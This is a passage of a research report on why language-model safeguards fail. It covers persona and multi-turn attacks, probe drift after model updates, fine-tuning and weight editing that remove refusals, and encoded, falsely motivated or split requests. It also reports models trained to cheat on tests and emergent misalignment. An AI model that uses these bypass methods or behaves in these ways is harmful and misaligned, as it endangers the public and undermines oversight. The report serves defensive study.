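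Those prompts were deliberate persona attacks, so the 60% does not measure failures among ordinary users. The only evidence on ordinary users is a few replayed conversations. All the users in the dialogues were simulated, and none of the three models was among the most capable of its time. Still, this experiment goes further than the others in linking a failure that involved no attacker to something inside the model that a developer could control.

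### OpenAI's repair

OpenAI changed ChatGPT in stages. In October 2025, its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* reported that work with more than 170 mental-health experts had cut unsatisfactory responses by 65% to 80%. According to The Decoder, the company said the updated model was over 95% reliable in longer, challenging conversations.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) described a second repair in May. The company revised its policies and training so that the model would recognise warning signs that build up over a conversation. It also added safety summaries, which are short factual notes on earlier signs of danger. A separate model writes them, and ChatGPT uses them in later conversations when there is a serious safety concern. The summaries counter dilution across chats by bringing old warning signs back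 into the model's context. OpenAI says it keeps them only for a limited time and does not use them as general memory.

OpenAI reports that safe responses in long single conversations improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. Across separate conversations on GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, they improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. The figures come from internal tests built around difficult cases, and OpenAI did not publish the rates of safe responses before and after the improvement.

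We can still put an upper limit on the old rate, because the new rate cannot exceed 100%. If "improved by 50%" means that the rate became one and a half times as high, the old rate was at most 67%. If it means a rise of 50 percentage points, the old rate was at most 50%. Either way, at least a third of responses in the self-harm test fell short before the update, far more than the 5% implied by October's 95% reliability figure. The two results need not conflict, since the tests and perhaps the models differed, but a single reliability figure means little unless readers know what test produced it.

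The size of the remaining problem is also unknown. An improvement of one half could mean that satisfactory responses rose from 20% to 30%, leaving 70% unsatisfactory, or from 60% to 90%, leaving 10%. OpenAI did not separate the effect of the new training from that of the summaries, so the results do not show which explanation of the original failure was right.

An error in a summary could make the model needlessly wary of a user in a later chat. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but 4.34 for factual accuracy. OpenAI found no meaningful difference in users' preferences between ordinary answers written with and without summaries, which suggests that such needless wariness is not common.

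### A test of ten chatbots

OpenAI tracks context because a request that looks ordinary alone can look dangerous beside what came before. In November and December 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, working with CNN, tested ten companies' products with requests of this kind. The testers set up accounts for 13-year-old boys in the United States and Ireland and went through 18 scenarios, including school shootings, assassinations and bombings of synagogues. They revealed the user's purpose through clues in the conversation, such as racist remarks or the vocabulary of misogynist forums, and then asked about places and weapons.

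The test produced 720 responses, according to IBTimes UK. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that about 75% gave practical help and 12% discouraged violence. ASIS International reports that Perplexity assisted in 100% of responses and Meta AI in 97%, while Snapchat's My AI and Anthropic's Claude refused more than half the time. Claude was the only chatbot that consistently discouraged users, doing so in 76% of responses. The center's summary, reproduced in *Summary of a report on 10 chatbots to assist in violent crimes*, lists seven cases in which Character.AI went beyond helping and encouraged violence.

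Gizmodo called the findings limited in scope and statistical rigour. If the testers divided the responses evenly, each chatbot gave 72. A measured rate near 50% would then have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way. The margin would be larger in practice because answers within one scenario resemble each other. Small differences between chatbots therefore mean little, but sampling error cannot explain the difference between a chatbot that always helps and one that usually refuses.

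These differences suggest that distribution shift is only part of the cause. A safeguard that weakens in unfamiliar conditions should still work some of the time, so a chatbot that helped every time seems more likely to have had no effective safeguard against such requests. Where a chatbot helped only some of the time, it may have had difficulty connecting clues scattered over several messages. A tester could check this by stating the plan and asking the question in a single message. If the chatbot then refused, the layout of the conversation had caused the failure. Claude's results show that the companies' existing methods could do much better than the average, although the test did not measure how many innocent questions a stricter chatbot would refuse.

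Several of the companies said they had made changes to improve safety since the testing ended. This may be true, but an earlier case shows why such claims need checking. OpenAI said that GPT-5, launched in August 2025, was safer than its predecessor. But when researchers repeated the questions from an earlier investigation by the center, 53% of responses contained harmful content, up from 43%, according to Better Internet for Kids (2026), an EU-hosted website. OpenAI's own tests had shown over 25% fewer unsatisfactory responses in mental-health emergencies. The company had also begun training the model to give partial answers to questions it might once have refused outright, and a test that counts any harmful content could score some of those answers as failures.

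### When the model changes beneath a classifier

Developers, as well as users, can put a safeguard in a situation it was not trained for. After a model update, the same request produces different internal numbers, so a linear probe, which reads those numbers, receives inputs unlike those it was trained on. Such a case counts as both a developer change and a distribution shift in this classification.

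Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) simulated the problem in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*. They ran 10,000 online comments, half of them toxic, through two small models from Alibaba's Qwen family to get an embedding of each comment, a list of about a thousand numbers that represents the text. They trained a simple classifier to detect toxicity from the embeddings. Then, to imitate a model update, they added random noise to the embeddings of the test comments without changing the classifier.

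They measured the result by ROC-AUC, the chance that the classifier gives a randomly chosen toxic comment a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. If two toxic comments score 0.9 and 0.4 and two harmless ones score 0.6 and 0.2, the toxic comment scores higher in three of the four toxic-harmless pairs, so the ROC-AUC is 75%. A perfect classifier reaches 100%, and guessing gives 50%.

Noise below 0.01 did little damage, but noise of size 0.02 cut the classifier's ROC-AUC from 85% to 50%, which is no better than chance. Its average confidence fell much less, from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of its errors had a confidence above 0.8. A developer who monitored only confidence would have seen a slight drop and missed the failure.

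Sahoo and colleagues equate the noise with a turn of about 1 degree in the embedding, but their formula implies a turn of roughly 30 degrees. The formula adds noise of size 0.02 separately to each of the embedding's 896 numbers, so the combined noise has a length of about 0.02 × √896 ≈ 0.6, compared with 1 for the embedding itself. They also report a collapse when they shifted every embedding in the same fixed direction. This is puzzling, because such a shift adds nearly the same amount to every score and should leave the ranking almost intact.

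The study also did not use a real update, and it covered only one set of comments and one simple type of classifier. According to its appendix, real updates may behave differently, and the size of drift in production is unknown. The result shows that such a classifier can fail without visible warning, but not that ordinary updates make it fail.

Two later studies used real changes to models and found less severe damage. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on two open-weight models and kept the probes fixed while the models changed. Compressing a model to make it cheaper to run reduced a probe's ROC-AUC by 5 percentage points or more in only 1% to 3% of cases. Further training did so in 43% to 54% of cases, and in about 14% it left the ROC-AUC below 70%. The information the probes relied on was usually still in the model, but in a slightly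 different place. Where the study tested repairs, a correction that needed no newly labelled examples fixed every damaged probe.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, examined 16 public model updates and found a failure that does not show up in ROC-AUC, which depends only on how a classifier ranks requests. ROC-AUC never moved by more than about 0.6 percentage points in their 18 comparisons. But if an update raises every score by the same amount, the ranking stays the same while many harmless requests cross the classifier's threshold. Shire and Kim had set each threshold to block 1% of harmless requests. After the update, that share at least doubled in 10 of the 18 comparisons and reached 15% in the worst case. In one comparison it fell by at least half, which made the classifier more permissive than its operator intended.

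In these tests, real updates mostly made the classifier too strict. An operator who responds by loosening the classifier or switching it off may replace this failure with a more dangerous one. Correcting the problem takes little work. In the group of nine comparisons that produced most of the false alarms, Shire and Kim restored the intended false-alarm rate by running a stored set of harmless requests through the new model and resetting the threshold.

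## Why does further training remove a model's refusals?

Many developers let customers fine-tune a model on their own examples so that it learns a house style or a specialised task. This can damage the model's refusals because fine-tuning changes the same parameters that safety training adjusted, and the standard method does nothing to preserve those earlier adjustments.

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) showed that retraining GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples made it answer nearly any harmful instruction. This cost less than $0.20 on OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Safety training, by comparison, uses thousands or millions of examples. The retrained model also answered kinds of request that were not among the ten, so it had learned to comply in general. Ten examples that rewarded obedience but contained nothing overtly harmful had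 a similar effect.

The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama 2 on popular public datasets of harmless instructions and answers. This also weakened refusals, but less. To measure the effect, they sent each model 330 requests in 11 categories that Meta's or OpenAI's policies prohibited, and GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5.

Qi and colleagues suggested two reasons why a model may lose its refusals by accident. It may forget its safety training as it learns something else, or training on purely helpful answers may shift it toward helpfulness at the expense of harmlessness. Both are plausible, but neither explains why ten examples are enough to remove refusals.

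### The first words of an answer

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) proposed an explanation in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They argued that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. If those tokens form an apology, the rest of the answer is harmless, but otherwise the model continues much as it would have without any safety training.

Refusals have very similar openings. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies to a set of harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Its base model, which Meta had not yet trained to refuse, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. Starting the base model's replies with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced that figure to 2.1%. The same opening reduced the figure for the base version of Google's Gemma from 85.4% to 1.0%. A base model has already learned from ordinary text that a refusal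 usually follows such an apology, so safety training can get most of its effect by making the apology likely.

To find out whether safety training really takes this shortcut, the researchers measured how much the two versions of a model differ at each position in an answer. At any position, a model gives every possible next token *w* a probability. If *P*(*w*) is the probability from the safety-trained model and *Q*(*w*) the one from the base model, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them is

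*D* = Σ *P*(*w*) · log(*P*(*w*) / *Q*(*w*)),

where the sum runs over all tokens. It is zero if the models agree exactly and grows as they differ.

Suppose that an answer can start with only two tokens, "I" and "Sure". The safety-trained model gives them probabilities of 98% and 2%, and the base model gives them 20% and 80%. The divergence between the two models, using natural logarithms, is about 1.48. Now suppose that thirty tokens into a harmful answer, the choice is between two ordinary words. The safety-trained model gives them 55% and 45%, and the base model gives them 50% each. The divergence is then about 0.005, so safety training has hardly changed what the model does at that point.

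Qi and colleagues calculated this divergence at each token of harmful answers to 330 requests, giving both versions the same request and the same preceding part of the answer. For both Llama and Gemma, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones.

The two stages of safety training help to explain the pattern. In one, the model imitates examples written by people, who don't naturally start explaining how to commit a burglary and then refuse. The other, reinforcement learning, scores only the model's own answers. Once the model reliably opens with an apology, it almost never gets halfway into a harmful answer, so training rarely penalises one. When the researchers supplied the beginning of a harmful answer, the chance that a safety-trained model would continue it rose from near zero to over 50% as the supplied part got longer.

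The same pattern explains why fine-tuning removes refusals so quickly. Fine-tuning reduces a loss, which for each token in an example is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives that token. A model that refuses might give the opening word of a harmful answer a probability of 0.1%, for a loss of 6.9, and a word in the middle a probability of 50%, for a loss of 0.7. Because the opening words have the largest losses, the first updates change their probabilities most. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmful examples, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

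These measurements show that the opening tokens change most during fine-tuning, but they do not prove that this change causes the loss of refusals. A second experiment provides stronger evidence. Qi and colleagues added a penalty to fine-tuning that discourages large shifts in the probabilities of the first tokens, and harmful examples then weakened the model's refusals less. They also tried to extend safety training beyond the first tokens, using examples that begin as a harmful answer and turn into a refusal partway through. This increased the divergence at later positions and often made the model more robust to common attacks.

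Later work has extended the effect of safety training deeper into the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trains models in stages and measures how strongly training suppresses each token of an unsafe answer. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, average suppression across three models was 9.0 with staged training, compared with 3.3 with a standard method. The models trained in stages were also more resistant when someone supplied the start of a harmful answer.

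The shallowness seems to be in the model's behaviour rather than in its recognition of harm. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) examined models' internal activations partway through harmful answers. The activations at the answer's own tokens showed little sign of harm, but when the researchers inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, a clear signal of harmfulness appeared, and it grew clearer as the answer went on. This fits the finding by Chua and colleagues that some attacks suppress a model's refusal signal but leave its harm signal active.

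### Who controls the weights

Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't recall or repair the copies, or see what anyone trains them to do. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering, eight of which involved further training. An automated judge scored the answers from 0 to 1 for how fully, specifically and convincingly they served a harmful request. For each combination of model and method, the researchers tried 40 configurations and kept the most harmful result that preserved at least 90% of the model's score on a test of general knowledge.

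Every model reached a harmfulness score above 0.74 under at least one method. The requirement to preserve general knowledge matters because a model that agrees to everything but knows little is not much help to a criminal. Without this requirement, one model's accuracy fell from 59% to 18% as its harmfulness score rose. The larger models were no more resistant than the smaller ones. After harmful fine-tuning, Qwen scored 0.81 with 8 billion parameters and 0.86 with 32 billion, while Llama scored 0.83 with 8 billion and 0.93 with 70 billion.

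An attacker doesn't need to know how to do this, because others have already removed the refusals from many models and shared them. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, hosted more than 6,500 models whose labels indicated that someone had removed their safeguards. The site's rules prohibit models designed for cyberattacks, but someone may remove a model's refusals for other reasons. A developer of one removal tool says the result is just an "answering machine". In early October the site took down one model openly marketed for attacks, but others with similar descriptions stayed up.

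Losing refusals matters more as open-weight models become more capable, and they trail closed models by only months. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, examined a Chinese open-weight model that can build complete software exploits on its own. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models running with their safeguards. Stokel-Walker reports that in a separate test, the Chinese model complied with every harmful request after the researchers removed its restrictions. Anthropic competes with the model's developer, but anyone can download the model and check the result.

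A developer that runs its own fine-tuning service keeps the weights and can inspect customers' data, test the retrained model and run separate classifiers alongside it. Inspecting the data is not enough alone. Halloran (2026), in *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models*, describes how an earlier team retrained GPT-4o through OpenAI's service despite its screening and cut refusals on standard tests by as much as 95.8%. Testing the retrained model would be a more direct check, since it measures the refusals themselves.

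Honest customers who fine-tune a model may not think to test whether its refusals still work. In 2023, Qi and colleagues imagined a school that fine-tunes a model as a tutor, trusts its original refusals and never finds out that they have weakened. *TamperBench* reports an average harmfulness score of 0.35 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct after training on harmless data, compared with 0.85 after malicious tampering. But the harmless-data score also comes from the most harmful of many configurations. Selecting the worst result makes sense when estimating the risk from an attacker, who will keep trying, but it exaggerates the risk to a customer who trains a model once with ordinary settings.

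Because honest customers want to keep the refusals, they can use remedies that an attacker would skip. One is to leave out the training examples most likely to do damage. *Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning via Push-Pull Distributional Alignment* (2026) gives each example a weight, chosen to minimise

(1 − *λ*) × (distance from a set of trusted examples) − *λ* × (distance from a set of harmful examples),

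where *λ* sets the balance between the two aims. The distances compare whole collections of examples, as a safety-trained model represents them internally. The method then trains only on the examples with the highest weights. Its developers report safer models with competitive performance on the customer's task. A fine-tuning service could apply the same selection to everything its customers upload.

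### What else changes when refusals disappear

A model that no longer refuses is not necessarily good at causing harm. Halloran compared two ways of removing refusals from six open-weight models, three of them ordinary chat models and three trained to reason at length before answering. The first is fine-tuning on data that includes some harmful examples. The second edits the parameters directly, without training, so that the model can no longer produce the internal signal that leads to a refusal.

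Neither method was clearly better at removing refusals, since each did better on three of the six models. Their side effects differed much more.

| Average change | Fine-tuning | Direct editing |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals, chat models | −62.3% | −74.4% |
| Refusals, reasoning models | −45.3% | −29.3% |
| False answers to factual questions | +8.9 points | +3.6 points |
| Summaries that misstate the source | +41.2 points | −1.7 points |
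| General ability | −13.4% | −2.2% |

Fine-tuning made the models much less reliable, while direct editing left them almost as able as before. The edited models were also 27.7% more successful than the fine-tuned ones at finding jailbreaks for other models. A model that refuses more often can still be more dangerous. In one reasoning model, fine-tuning cut refusals from 81.2% to 34.8%, but the share of requests for help with cyberattacks that it usefully answered also fell, from 80.5% to 60.1%. Direct editing cut refusals only to 70.6%, but the model remained as useful to an attacker as before.

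Some of these models refused few requests in the cyberattack test even before anyone tampered with them. Llama-3.1-8B refused 98.4% of requests in a general test of harmful requests but assisted with 98.1% of those in the cyberattack test. Either its safety training had not covered such requests or the model failed to classify them as harmful. Across the six models, the average rate of assistance was 82% before tampering, 87% after fine-tuning and 92% after direct editing.

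Halloran found that further fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless instructions partly remedies direct editing. It made the edited models 37.5% less successful at attacking other models and had little effect on their reliability. A company that has downloaded an edited model could use this method to make it safer, but an attacker has no reason to.

### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

Besides removing refusals, fine-tuning can make a model behave badly even when the user hasn't asked for anything harmful. In 2025 Betley and colleagues reported that a model fine-tuned on a narrow task, writing insecure code, also behaved badly in conversations unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

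He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, reproduced the effect with the same code examples on GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They asked the retrained model eight open-ended questions 100 times each, and another model classified 29.5% of the answers as misaligned. In one example, a user mentions being bored and the model suggests expired medications. With only eight questions, the exact rate depends heavily on the choice of questions, though the researchers also checked their results on 48 others. The effect was weak in a smaller model, Qwen3-4B.

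A change in the character the model plays would explain this more naturally than the shallow account of safety training does. The shallow account doesn't obviously apply, because a reply to a bored user doesn't normally begin with a refusal that fine-tuning could remove. An assistant that slips flaws into a user's program without a warning is acting like someone who means harm, and the easiest way for a model to produce many such programs may be to become more like that person in general. Work by Lu and colleagues on the "assistant axis" makes this more plausible by linking harmful answers to a drift away from the trained character.

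Inoculation prompting, a proposed prevention, seems to rest on the same idea. It trains the model on the insecure code under a system prompt that describes a malicious assistant. Because the prompt accounts for the bad code, the training should change the model's behaviour less when the prompt is absent. If the explanation is right, the meaning of the examples matters as well as their subject, and a company could cause the problem by accident by training a model on its own old, badly written software. A test of refusals could miss the damage, because the misbehaviour appears in answers to harmless questions.

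### Training that resists tampering

Since a developer can't control what happens to published weights, researchers have tried to make refusals hard to remove before release. Many of these defences rehearse the attack. If *θ* stands for the model's parameters, training minimises

*L*(*θ*) + *λ* · *R*(*θ*′),

where *L* is the ordinary training loss, *θ*′ stands for the parameters after a short simulated attack, and *R* is large if that attack has made the model harmful. The developer thus looks for parameters from which a few steps of harmful training lead nowhere useful. Other defences make refusals withstand small changes to the weights or internal signals, or scramble the information that harmful training would exploit. Some set a trap, so that harmful training ruins the model's general ability.

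According to a review cited in *TamperBench*, developers of defences against further training often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, but outside testers found that the best defences lasted several hundred. When Hossain and colleagues tested TAR, a well-known defence that trains a model against simulated attacks, it lowered one model's worst harmfulness score by 0.12. It also cut accuracy on the general knowledge test from about 45% to 18%, before anyone had attacked the model. Part of that drop came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers.

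In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) reviewed fifteen defences and concluded that each is designed to withstand only a limited attack, such as a small change to the weights or a short run of simulated training. The developer must set that limit before release, and the attacker can then train past it. There is no particular reason to expect a defence built against ten steps of training to withstand a thousand.

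They then applied six of the defences to four open-weight models and ran the same attack on each combination at three speeds, for a total of 72 runs. In every run, the model was more harmful at the end than at release. The harmfulness score, again from 0 to 1, rose by 0.372 on average.

That count overstates how uniformly the defences failed, because it includes a run in which harmfulness rose by only 0.022. A comparison with undefended models is more informative. On Llama-3.1-8B, at the fastest speed, the six defended models ended with harmfulness scores between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended model with 0.528, so the defences made almost no difference. On another model, Zephyr, a defence called VAA kept the harmfulness score below 0.07 throughout. However, the defended Zephyr started with a capability score of 0.425, compared with 0.664 for the undefended version, so the developer would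 have had a much weaker product.

In some runs the attack succeeded but also made the model less capable. On Qwen3-8B, the model with the VAA defence became more harmful, but its capability score fell from 0.455 to 0.255. The attacker would have a model that complies with harmful requests but performs them poorly, so the defence partly succeeded even though the run counts among the 72. Zloczower and colleagues ran each attack only once, with one set of harmful examples, so the differences between individual defences are uncertain, but the overall erosion is much less likely to be due to chance.

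A defence that only delays an attacker does little to protect open weights, because one persistent person can remove a model's refusals and upload it for everyone else. It may be more useful on a fine-tuning service, where the developer limits how long customers train. *TamperBench* includes a weakened attack, with little training and few harmful examples. After the researchers tuned one defence, Booster, against this attack, it lowered the harmfulness score on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07, but on a Llama model only from 0.56 to 0.41. Against the full attack, every version of Booster left the score at 0.82 or higher.

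### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

All of these defences protect a model's unwillingness to share what it knows. *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 study, instead filtered dangerous material out of the original training data. If a model never learned how to make a pathogen more dangerous, removing its refusals will not reveal the method. An attacker would have to teach it the subject, which requires the dangerous texts and should take far more training than removing refusals. Hossain and colleagues did not test this approach, and their finding that tampering works on every model applies only to refusals.

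Filtering also has limits. A filtered model could still work with dangerous material that a user pastes into the conversation or that it finds with a search tool. Filtering also requires developers to separate dangerous knowledge from useful knowledge. That may be possible for some areas of biology, but the skills for attacking software overlap heavily with those for writing and repairing it. Filtering therefore could not easily have made GLM-5.3 safe without making it a worse programmer. It would also do little about emergent misalignment, since giving reckless advice takes no specialised knowledge. Developers must decide to filter before the main training run, so filtering cannot help with models people have already downloaded.

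### Making a correction last

Developers also need to remove bad behaviour they discover after training, and to be sure that it doesn't return when customers fine-tune the model. He and colleagues studied this with two models they had deliberately trained to misbehave. One cheated on multiple-choice questions whenever the prompt hinted at a wrong answer. The other was the model with emergent misalignment.

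The PEARL training method is based on the idea that a correction is shallow if the model has only practised answers that are good from the start. It uses bad answers collected from the misbehaving model and cut off at random points. During reinforcement learning, the model sometimes starts from the user's prompt as usual and sometimes from one of these unfinished bad answers, and it earns a reward for recovering. PEARL was compared with ordinary reinforcement learning and with simple imitation of good answers.

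The table shows how often the cheating version of GPT-OSS-20B switched from a right answer to the wrong one given in the hint. Before any correction, it did so 70.3% of the time.

| Correction method | Right after correction | After 6,000 unrelated examples | After 2,000 examples of cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of good answers | 5.9% | 11.1% | 35.5% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 6.6% | 12.4% | 36.3% |
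| PEARL | 2.0% | 4.1% | 21.8% |

With the first two methods, training on unrelated reasoning problems nearly doubled the cheating, even though this was not the aim. The researchers also tried teaching recovery by imitation alone, adapting the deeper safety training that Qi and colleagues proposed in 2024. After training on 2,000 examples of cheating, that model cheated 35.4% of the time, no better than with plain imitation. For this behaviour, having the model practise recovery helped the correction last, but showing it examples of recovery did not.

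PEARL did best against emergent misalignment. It reduced misaligned answers from 29.5% to 1.02%, and the rate stayed below 2% after training on 18,000 more examples of insecure code. With imitation, the rate started at 3.83% and rose to 14.82%. But on the smaller Qwen3-4B, imitation resisted further training on 2,000 examples of cheating better than PEARL did. He and colleagues attribute this to how narrow the behaviour is, since a developer who knows exactly what triggers the cheating can train against it directly.

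Neither behaviour is a refusal, so it is not yet known whether PEARL would also protect refusals. Its resistance to unrelated training is promising for customers who don't want to undo the correction. The result is less encouraging for open weights, because training on 2,000 examples raised PEARL's cheating rate about tenfold, and that is not many examples for someone who wants to restore a behaviour.

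## How do disguised requests get past refusal training?

An attacker can disguise a harmful request through its text alone, without changing the model's weights or settings. The attacker can disguise the request's form by rewriting it, for instance by encoding it, so that it no longer looks like anything in the safety training. The attacker can disguise its purpose by asking plainly but giving a false reason. The attacker can also disguise a harmful task by division, splitting it into parts that each look harmless. Attackers often combine these methods, but each hides something different from the model, so a remedy for one may not work against another.

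### Disguised form

If mismatched generalization is real, a model that learns to read a new kind of text should become useful in it before it becomes safe in it. Li and colleagues tested this in September 2026 with the artificial codes mentioned earlier. Other researchers had used codes mainly to attack models. Li and colleagues used them in a controlled test, changing the form of a text while keeping its meaning, and measured usefulness and harmfulness together.

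Each code is a fixed rule for rewriting text. The rule is reversible, so it loses no information, and simple, so reading the result takes no puzzle-solving. It also produces text unlike any ordinary language. If *x* is a plain request and *T*(*x*) the same request in code, the study compares

*U*(*x*) with *U*(*T*(*x*)), and *A*(*x*) with *A*(*T*(*x*)),

where *U* is the share of useful tasks the model gets right and *A* is the share of harmful requests that get an unsafe answer. The researchers decoded the answers before scoring them. If safety training had taught a model to respond to meaning alone, *A* should change about as little as *U*.

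At first the models could not use the code. GPT-4.1 mini got every coded task wrong and gave no harmful answers. The researchers then fine-tuned it and four open-weight models on coded text, and evaluated them on 100 questions from each of several standard tests and 100 harmful requests. The table gives the average of three runs, first in plain text and then in code.

| Fine-tuned model | General knowledge | Maths problems | Unsafe answers |
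|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 35.0% → 37.0% | 63.3% → 64.3% | 3.7% → 67.7% |
| Gemma-7B | 36.7% → 28.0% | 54.7% → 55.3% | 18.7% → 69.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54.7% → 40.0% | 75.0% → 4.7% | 3.7% → 67.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 32.3% → 29.0% | 52.7% → 54.0% | 80.3% → 78.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 62.7% → 53.0% | 83.0% → 88.0% | 13.3% → 74.3% |

Four of the five models answered harmful requests far more often when the requests were in code, and most of them stayed nearly as useful. Mistral was the exception only because it already answered most harmful requests in plain text. Qwen lost almost all its ability to do maths but still gave unsafe answers two thirds of the time.

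In these runs, however, a tenth of the training examples were harmful, so the researchers had partly taught the models to comply. A further run with Llama3-8B is better evidence, because it used only harmless examples. The model gave unsafe answers to 1.7% of plain requests and 40.3% of coded ones, while its maths score was 67.0% in plain text and 64.3% in code. When a fifth of the training examples were harmful, it gave unsafe answers to 79.7% of coded requests. Learning to read the code therefore accounted for about half of that rate.

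The effect also appeared in two commercial models without retraining, when the researchers put examples of the code into the prompt and left the developers' safeguards in place. Gemini 3 Flash's rate of unsafe answers rose from 2.3% to 43.0%, while its score fell by at most 7.3 percentage points on any test of usefulness. Claude 4 Sonnet's rate of unsafe answers rose from 0% to 12.0%. Li and colleagues suggest that provider filtering can limit the effect, as can reasoning in which the model inspects a request before answering.

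The gap is less surprising than it looks, because the fine-tuning gave models plenty of practice at doing useful work in encoded text but apparently none at refusing in it. A fairer comparison would add a few encoded refusals to the training and count how many it takes to close the gap. If a dozen were enough, a developer could easily fix the weakness for any format it knew about. The harmful requests also came from AdvBench, a public list from 2023. Developers may well have trained their models to refuse those requests in plain text, which would make the plain-text rates look unusually good.

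When the researchers damaged the coded text, the model usually completed fewer useful tasks and gave fewer unsafe answers. When they deleted many characters, it could do almost none of the useful tasks and gave unsafe answers to only 0.7% of requests. When they inserted stray characters instead, it again could do almost none of the useful tasks but still gave unsafe answers to 36.0% of requests. A model needs every number to solve a maths problem, but it can perhaps start answering a harmful request after making out a few words.

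The gap also appears in behaviors other than refusal. In encoded text, Gemini 3 Flash sided with a user's mistaken opinion 68.7% of the time, up from 52.0%, and chose an unsupported stereotype 15.7% of the time, up from 2.0%. GPT-4.1 mini changed in the same direction on both. Several trained behaviors therefore seem to depend partly on the form of the text. However, the study used only artificial character-level codes, which few people use with chatbots, so its results are weak evidence of how often ordinary rewording succeeds.

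### Disguised purpose

A plain question with a false reason attached is much easier to write than a coded request. GAO's investigators probably used this method to get attack plans from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in their covert tests in spring 2026.

GAO chose the four platforms for their popularity and randomly assigned two to the bomb scenario and two to the electrical grid scenario. According to Brinsa, it decided in advance to end each test when a platform produced potentially feasible information, or after 24 working hours without any. All four produced such information in under 12 working hours. The investigators started on free accounts and later paid for three ordinary subscriptions to get higher usage limits, so cost would not have been a barrier.

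Four successes in four tests is a small sample, but it gives a rough lower bound on the success rate. If every 24-hour attempt had the same chance *p* of success, the chance of four successes in a row would be *p*⁴, which is below 5% unless *p* is at least 47%. A persistent investigator therefore probably had at least about an even chance of success on products like these. This estimate applies to a whole series of questions rather than a single one, and an ordinary user might be less skilled than GAO's staff.

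GAO says only that it used "common safeguard-bypassing techniques", and it was right to leave out the details. The tests are connected to disguised requests by a letter from Anthropic, in which, Mascaro reports, the company did not dispute that a determined tester can get harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request. That concession is general, and Anthropic said in the same letter that it could not verify GAO's findings. The investigators may also have used other techniques.

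GAO checked the answers more thoroughly than most tests of chatbots do. Besides the bomb squad commander, it consulted a director at an association of electric companies. Its investigators located suggested materials, checked whether buying them would trigger a report to the authorities, and visited suggested sites. FedScoop reports that the experts thought the explosives would detonate and that the attack on the grid would have an impact. The visits also revealed mistakes about the sites' layouts.

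These mistakes do not overturn the finding, because GAO's standard was whether a person "would likely be able to carry out" plans made with the information. GAO did not claim that an attack would succeed, and it could not verify every step because of safety and time constraints. It also did not measure how far a similar person would have got with a search engine in the same 12 hours, so it is uncertain how much the chatbots helped.

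The other companies said little about the cause in their replies. Google pointed out that GAO had tested earlier models. OpenAI acknowledged that work remains, and SpaceXAI said it was working to improve safety with each release. If the investigators got past the safeguards by stating a false purpose, a newer model is safer only to the extent that its developer has changed how the model treats stated purposes.

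#### Persuasion without a change of content

GAO's tests cannot separate the effect of a false reason from that of persistence. *Call Me a Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), an experiment at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, came closer to isolating the effect of the reason given. It tested seven classic principles of persuasion from psychology, such as appealing to authority or securing a small commitment first, on GPT-4o mini. The experiment used two requests, one for an insult and one for help making a regulated drug, and compared each persuasive version with a matched control. Over 28,000 conversations, the model complied about 33% of the time with the controls and 72% of the time with the persuasive versions.

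The model could understand the request equally well in both versions. The versions differed in the reason to comply, which is how competing objectives would produce a failure. An invented authority is a disguise because it misrepresents who is asking or why, but some persuasion, such as flattery, need not conceal anything.

The experiment used a small model and fairly mild requests, and the effects were much weaker in a pilot with the larger GPT-4o. The model also complied with 33% of the control requests, so persuasion may work best on borderline requests and do far less for a request to plan a massacre. GAO's result suggests that even serious requests can succeed, but its investigators asked follow-up questions for hours rather than sending one persuasive message.

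### Disguise by division

A model that judges one message at a time can miss a harmful request when a user splits it into parts that look harmless. A burglar could similarly ask one neighbour when a family goes on holiday, another when the gardener comes, and a third whether the dog barks at strangers, and each neighbour could answer without seeing anything wrong. The model may even judge each part correctly, because someone with an innocent purpose might ask the same thing, and refusing that person would be a false positive.

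Researchers at the networking company Cisco tested a gradual version of this in July 2026. According to The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, they steered conversations around the restrictions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini and obtained information about biological weapons within five turns. Across 15 models from five companies, the success rate ranged from 8% to 88%.

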